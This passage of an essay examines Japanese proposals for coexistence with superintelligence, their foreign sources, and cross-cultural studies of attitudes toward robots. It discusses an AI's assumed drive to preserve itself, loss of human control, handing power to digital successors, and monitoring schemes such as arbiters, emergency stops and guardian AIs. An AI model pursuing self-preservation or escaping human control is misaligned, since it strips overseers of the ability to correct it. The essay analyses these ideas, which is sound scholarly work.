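These are his own recollections, but they are plausible. They suggest that he thought of self-improving AI independently, though not that he was first. They concern how AI might become superintelligent, not how people could live with it.

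By the time he wrote about coexistence, he already had contact with English-language researchers. Around 2011 or 2012 he answered a survey by Bostrom and others about when human-level AI would arrive, and estimated 2023. His vision of an ecosystem of people and AIs came three or four years later. He told his interviewers that "existential risk" was hard to translate because a literal Japanese version, "survival risk", has different nuances.

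The 2024 proposal for Post-Singularity Symbiosis depends heavily on foreign work. Yamakawa cited Bostrom and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the claim that a lasting superintelligence would try to preserve itself. Omohundro had written about the likely drives of advanced AI in 2008. Yamakawa also cited Bostrom on the arrival of a superintelligence beyond human control, Yudkowsky on the difficulty of preserving human values, and Russell on how machines could estimate those values. The 2019 peacekeeping paper had also cited Torres.

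| Subject | Foreign source | Japanese addition |
|---|---|---|
| Motives of a superintelligence | Omohundro and Bostrom on instrumental convergence | A research programme for living with an AI that has such motives |
| Number of superintelligences | Bostrom's single-ruler and multipolar scenarios | Takahashi's ecosystem and upper-bound scenarios |
| Peace among AIs | Research on multi-agent planning | Yamakawa's system of arbiters, monitors and emergency stops |
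| Handover of power | Tegmark's scenarios | The argument that a digital society could outlast a biological one |
| Lasting ethical norms | Maynard Smith's evolutionarily stable strategies | A plan for people and AIs to form norms together |

The Japanese authors took most of their assumptions about superintelligence from abroad, but worked out for themselves much of what should follow from them. Takahashi's ecosystem and Yamakawa's system of arbitration seem the most Japanese in origin. Researchers elsewhere have made similar proposals for coexistence, so even the ideas this group came up with itself may not be uniquely Japanese.

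### What the authors say about culture

The interviewers asked Yamakawa whether people in Japan see AI differently from people in the West. He said first that people in different countries are more alike than different. He then described a traditional belief that spirits, or *kami*, dwell in all things, and suggested that it blurs the boundaries between people, other living things and machines. His examples from popular culture were Astro Boy, a robot child, and Doraemon, a robot cat, who both live among humans.

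In 2024 he was more cautious and wanted Post-Singularity Symbiosis to serve all of humanity without relying on any particular culture. He warned that his Japanese background would undoubtedly influence the proposal and could bias it, although it might also provide a unique perspective. A year later, in the announcement of the manifesto, he treated this background as an advantage and wrote that the initiative drew on a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions.

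This explanation is much older than the manifesto. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Osamu Tezuka, the creator of Astro Boy, who connected Buddhism with robots. He said that the Japanese don't separate man from the insects and rocks around him, so they easily accept robots too.

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho set out the religious argument in more detail in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2008). Shinto derives from animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, and if a stone can have a spirit, perhaps a robot can too. In the Bible, by contrast, God makes man in his own image, so a person who builds a humanlike machine may seem to usurp God's role. But they noted that few Japanese people today believe that Shinto or Buddhism is literally true. If religion matters, it probably does so through habits and attitudes that have outlasted the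 beliefs.

They also gave reasons that don't require animism. Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained their workers, while American companies more often dismissed them. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resent a robot, whatever their religion. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States, so people there also had more chance to get used to them. Yam, Tan and colleagues also named history and exposure alongside religion in a later review, *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (2023).

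Japanese popular culture gives mixed support to coexistence. Astro Boy makes his own moral choices. His maker builds him to replace a son and then rejects him, and a kinder professor guides him towards fighting crime. But a boy detective operates the giant robot Ironman by remote control, and a human pilots Gundam, a robotic suit of armour. These stories could teach that robots make good companions, or that a powerful robot needs a human at the controls.

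People may also be wrong about how culture has influenced them. Several robotics professors and students in Japan told interviewers that the robot heroes of their childhood had led them into the field, but other Japanese researchers doubted such claims. MacDorman and colleagues warned that people who are unsure of their own motives may repeat whatever explanation is popular. Yamakawa's remarks about *kami* and Astro Boy show how he understands his work, but they are weak evidence of what led him to it.

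### Do people in Japan see robots differently?

Early surveys didn't find that people in Japan were especially fond of robots. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Japanese participants worried more about the social influence of robots than Chinese or Dutch participants did. A larger comparison of six countries in 2007 found that Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were particularly concerned about the emotional side. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that people who see more robots may know more about their shortcomings. But they recruited participants from groups with special interests, such as online robot forums, so their results may not apply to whole countries.

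MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at one American and one Japanese university using implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who responds faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones probably associates robots with something unpleasant. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots.

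In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) gave implicit tests and a questionnaire to 320 people from Japan and the Netherlands. On a scale from 14 (least negative attitude to robots) to 70 (most negative), young Japanese participants averaged 38.0 and young Dutch participants 43.6. The averages in an older group were almost identical. The overall difference between the countries was not statistically significant in either age group, though it came close in the younger one. In the implicit tests, participants slightly preferred humans to robots, with no significant difference between the countries. Diana and colleagues called the belief that Japanese culture is generally more positive about artificial agents an "erroneous speculation".

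A much larger study gives the animism explanation more support. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, asked 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States to judge 13 kinds of mistreatment, such as repeatedly firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. The Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

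In Japan, people who scored higher on animism showed more moral concern for robots, while in the United States, people who put humans at the centre of the world showed less. These values explained the differences among participants better than religious belief or attendance did. The researchers measured animism with statements such as that a hand-made object acquires part of its maker's soul, and left out a set of questions closely tied to Shinto. They combined this measure with one of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in things. The results therefore suggest that a habit of treating objects as if they were alive matters more than Shinto doctrine. But the correlation doesn't show that animism causes the concern or accounts for the whole difference between the countries.

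### Cooperation when money is at stake

People don't always act on the attitudes they report, so experiments with real money are a useful check. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 from an earlier American study. Each person played one game, once, with either a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

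Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma. Others played a trust game, in which the first player can take 30 points for each side or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Role | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI | US, with human | US, with AI |
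|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the trust game | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player in the trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese and American participants differed most clearly in the second player's choice. Americans were much more willing to exploit an AI that had trusted them than a human who had. Their cooperation rate was 41 percentage points lower with an AI than with a human, while the drop in Japan was only 10 points. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also felt more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

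Karpus and colleagues overstated their finding when they wrote in their summary that this exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. They calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed there, so the Japanese may well exploit AIs a little more than humans. The evidence that they do so less than Americans is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

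The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Karpus and colleagues said a belief that robots have feelings might explain it, but called this speculation. Japanese participants might instead care more about their reputation, even with a machine, or be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's score. The researchers used "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives, so their results could also reflect differences in language, politics or the economy.

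### Being kind to a machine and giving it power

The coexistence proposals are about an AI that has power over people. In the trust game, the first player's choice is closer to that situation than the second player's, because a first player who cooperates lets the AI decide the result, while the second player has power over the AI. As first players, 79% of the Japanese and 78% of the Americans trusted the AI. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people in Japan are more willing than Americans to let an AI decide what happens to them, though at most ¥200 was at stake and the games took place in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

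Friendly attitudes to robots don't imply acceptance of AI that nobody can control. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt a robot may still want a switch that turns it off. The questionnaires also asked about robots that exist or that participants could easily picture, not about a superintelligence that could overrule a government.

Culture also does little to explain how Yamakawa's views changed. His background was the same in March 2017, when he suggested a network kill switch, and in 2024, when he adopted loss of control as a working assumption. How strong his reasons for that assumption are does not depend on the country.

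A cultural explanation is more plausible for the moral parts of the proposals. Yamakawa thinks people should respect the dignity of AIs that can suffer, and Okamoto wants to give AIs rights. Both ideas fit the greater concern for robots that Ikari and colleagues found in Japan. Karpus and colleagues report that *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) also found that people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. But its full title describes judgments of blame in the two countries as "parallel", so people can disagree about what robots feel and still judge the robots' actions in much the same way.

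### Disagreement within Japan

Japanese culture has not led all AI researchers in Japan to the same conclusion. Koichi Hori, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, argued for human control in *「ＡＩ研究開発ガイドライン」へむけて* ("Towards AI research and development guidelines"), a set of slides and a draft essay that he submitted to a government committee in October 2016 (Hori, 2016). Hori thought AI should amplify people's intelligence rather than replace them. He imagined many small tools that citizens could choose for themselves, and worried that a few giant companies would dominate the market.

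He proposed that AI should be transparent, able to explain itself, traceable and controllable, and he called controllability the most important. As an experienced engineer, he could hardly believe that any engineer would accept an uncontrollable machine. His view was not unusual in official circles, since an earlier committee had included controllability among eight proposed principles for AI development.

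In his slides, Hori considered the objection that the singularity is by definition the point at which people lose control. He answered that people should do whatever they can to avoid reaching that point. Yamakawa later built his research programme around the situation Hori wanted to prevent. Their positions are compatible in principle, because people can try to prevent a loss of control and also prepare for one.

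They disagree more sharply about whether people should hand over power. Hori had heard quite a few people say they could accept human extinction through AI as natural evolution. He rejected this because people invent AI, and he thought it natural for humanity to seek its own survival. His objection applies directly to the "life revolution" of Yamakawa and Matsuo, in which digital descendants eventually replace humanity. Hori also thought his dignity lay in deciding for himself what to do, which would be hard to reconcile with AI-led governance. But he allowed that a reasonable AI boss might be better than an unreasonable human one.

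Despite these differences, Hori anticipated part of Yamakawa's later work. He expected intelligence to spread through many connected devices rather than form a single superintelligence, and he feared that people could not directly control all of them. He therefore proposed "guardian AI", which would watch other AI systems and prevent undesirable results, somewhat like more intelligent antivirus software. This resembles the AI immune system that Yamakawa presented in 2025, except that Hori wanted each person to be able to customise their guardian.

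Personal guardians would give citizens more say, but they could work against each other. One person's guardian might block a camera to protect their privacy, while a neighbour's might need the same camera to detect burglars. As with Yamakawa's immune system, people would need a way to control the guardians. Hori and Yamakawa both cited Bostrom, so they drew on some of the same foreign work as well as the same national culture.

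More recent disagreement comes from people close to Yamakawa. Iwahashi thinks people themselves should design an AI's motivations, which is close to conventional alignment. A researcher in Japan could also work on alignment or control at ALIGN, the parent organisation of Yamakawa's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, without accepting that people will lose control.
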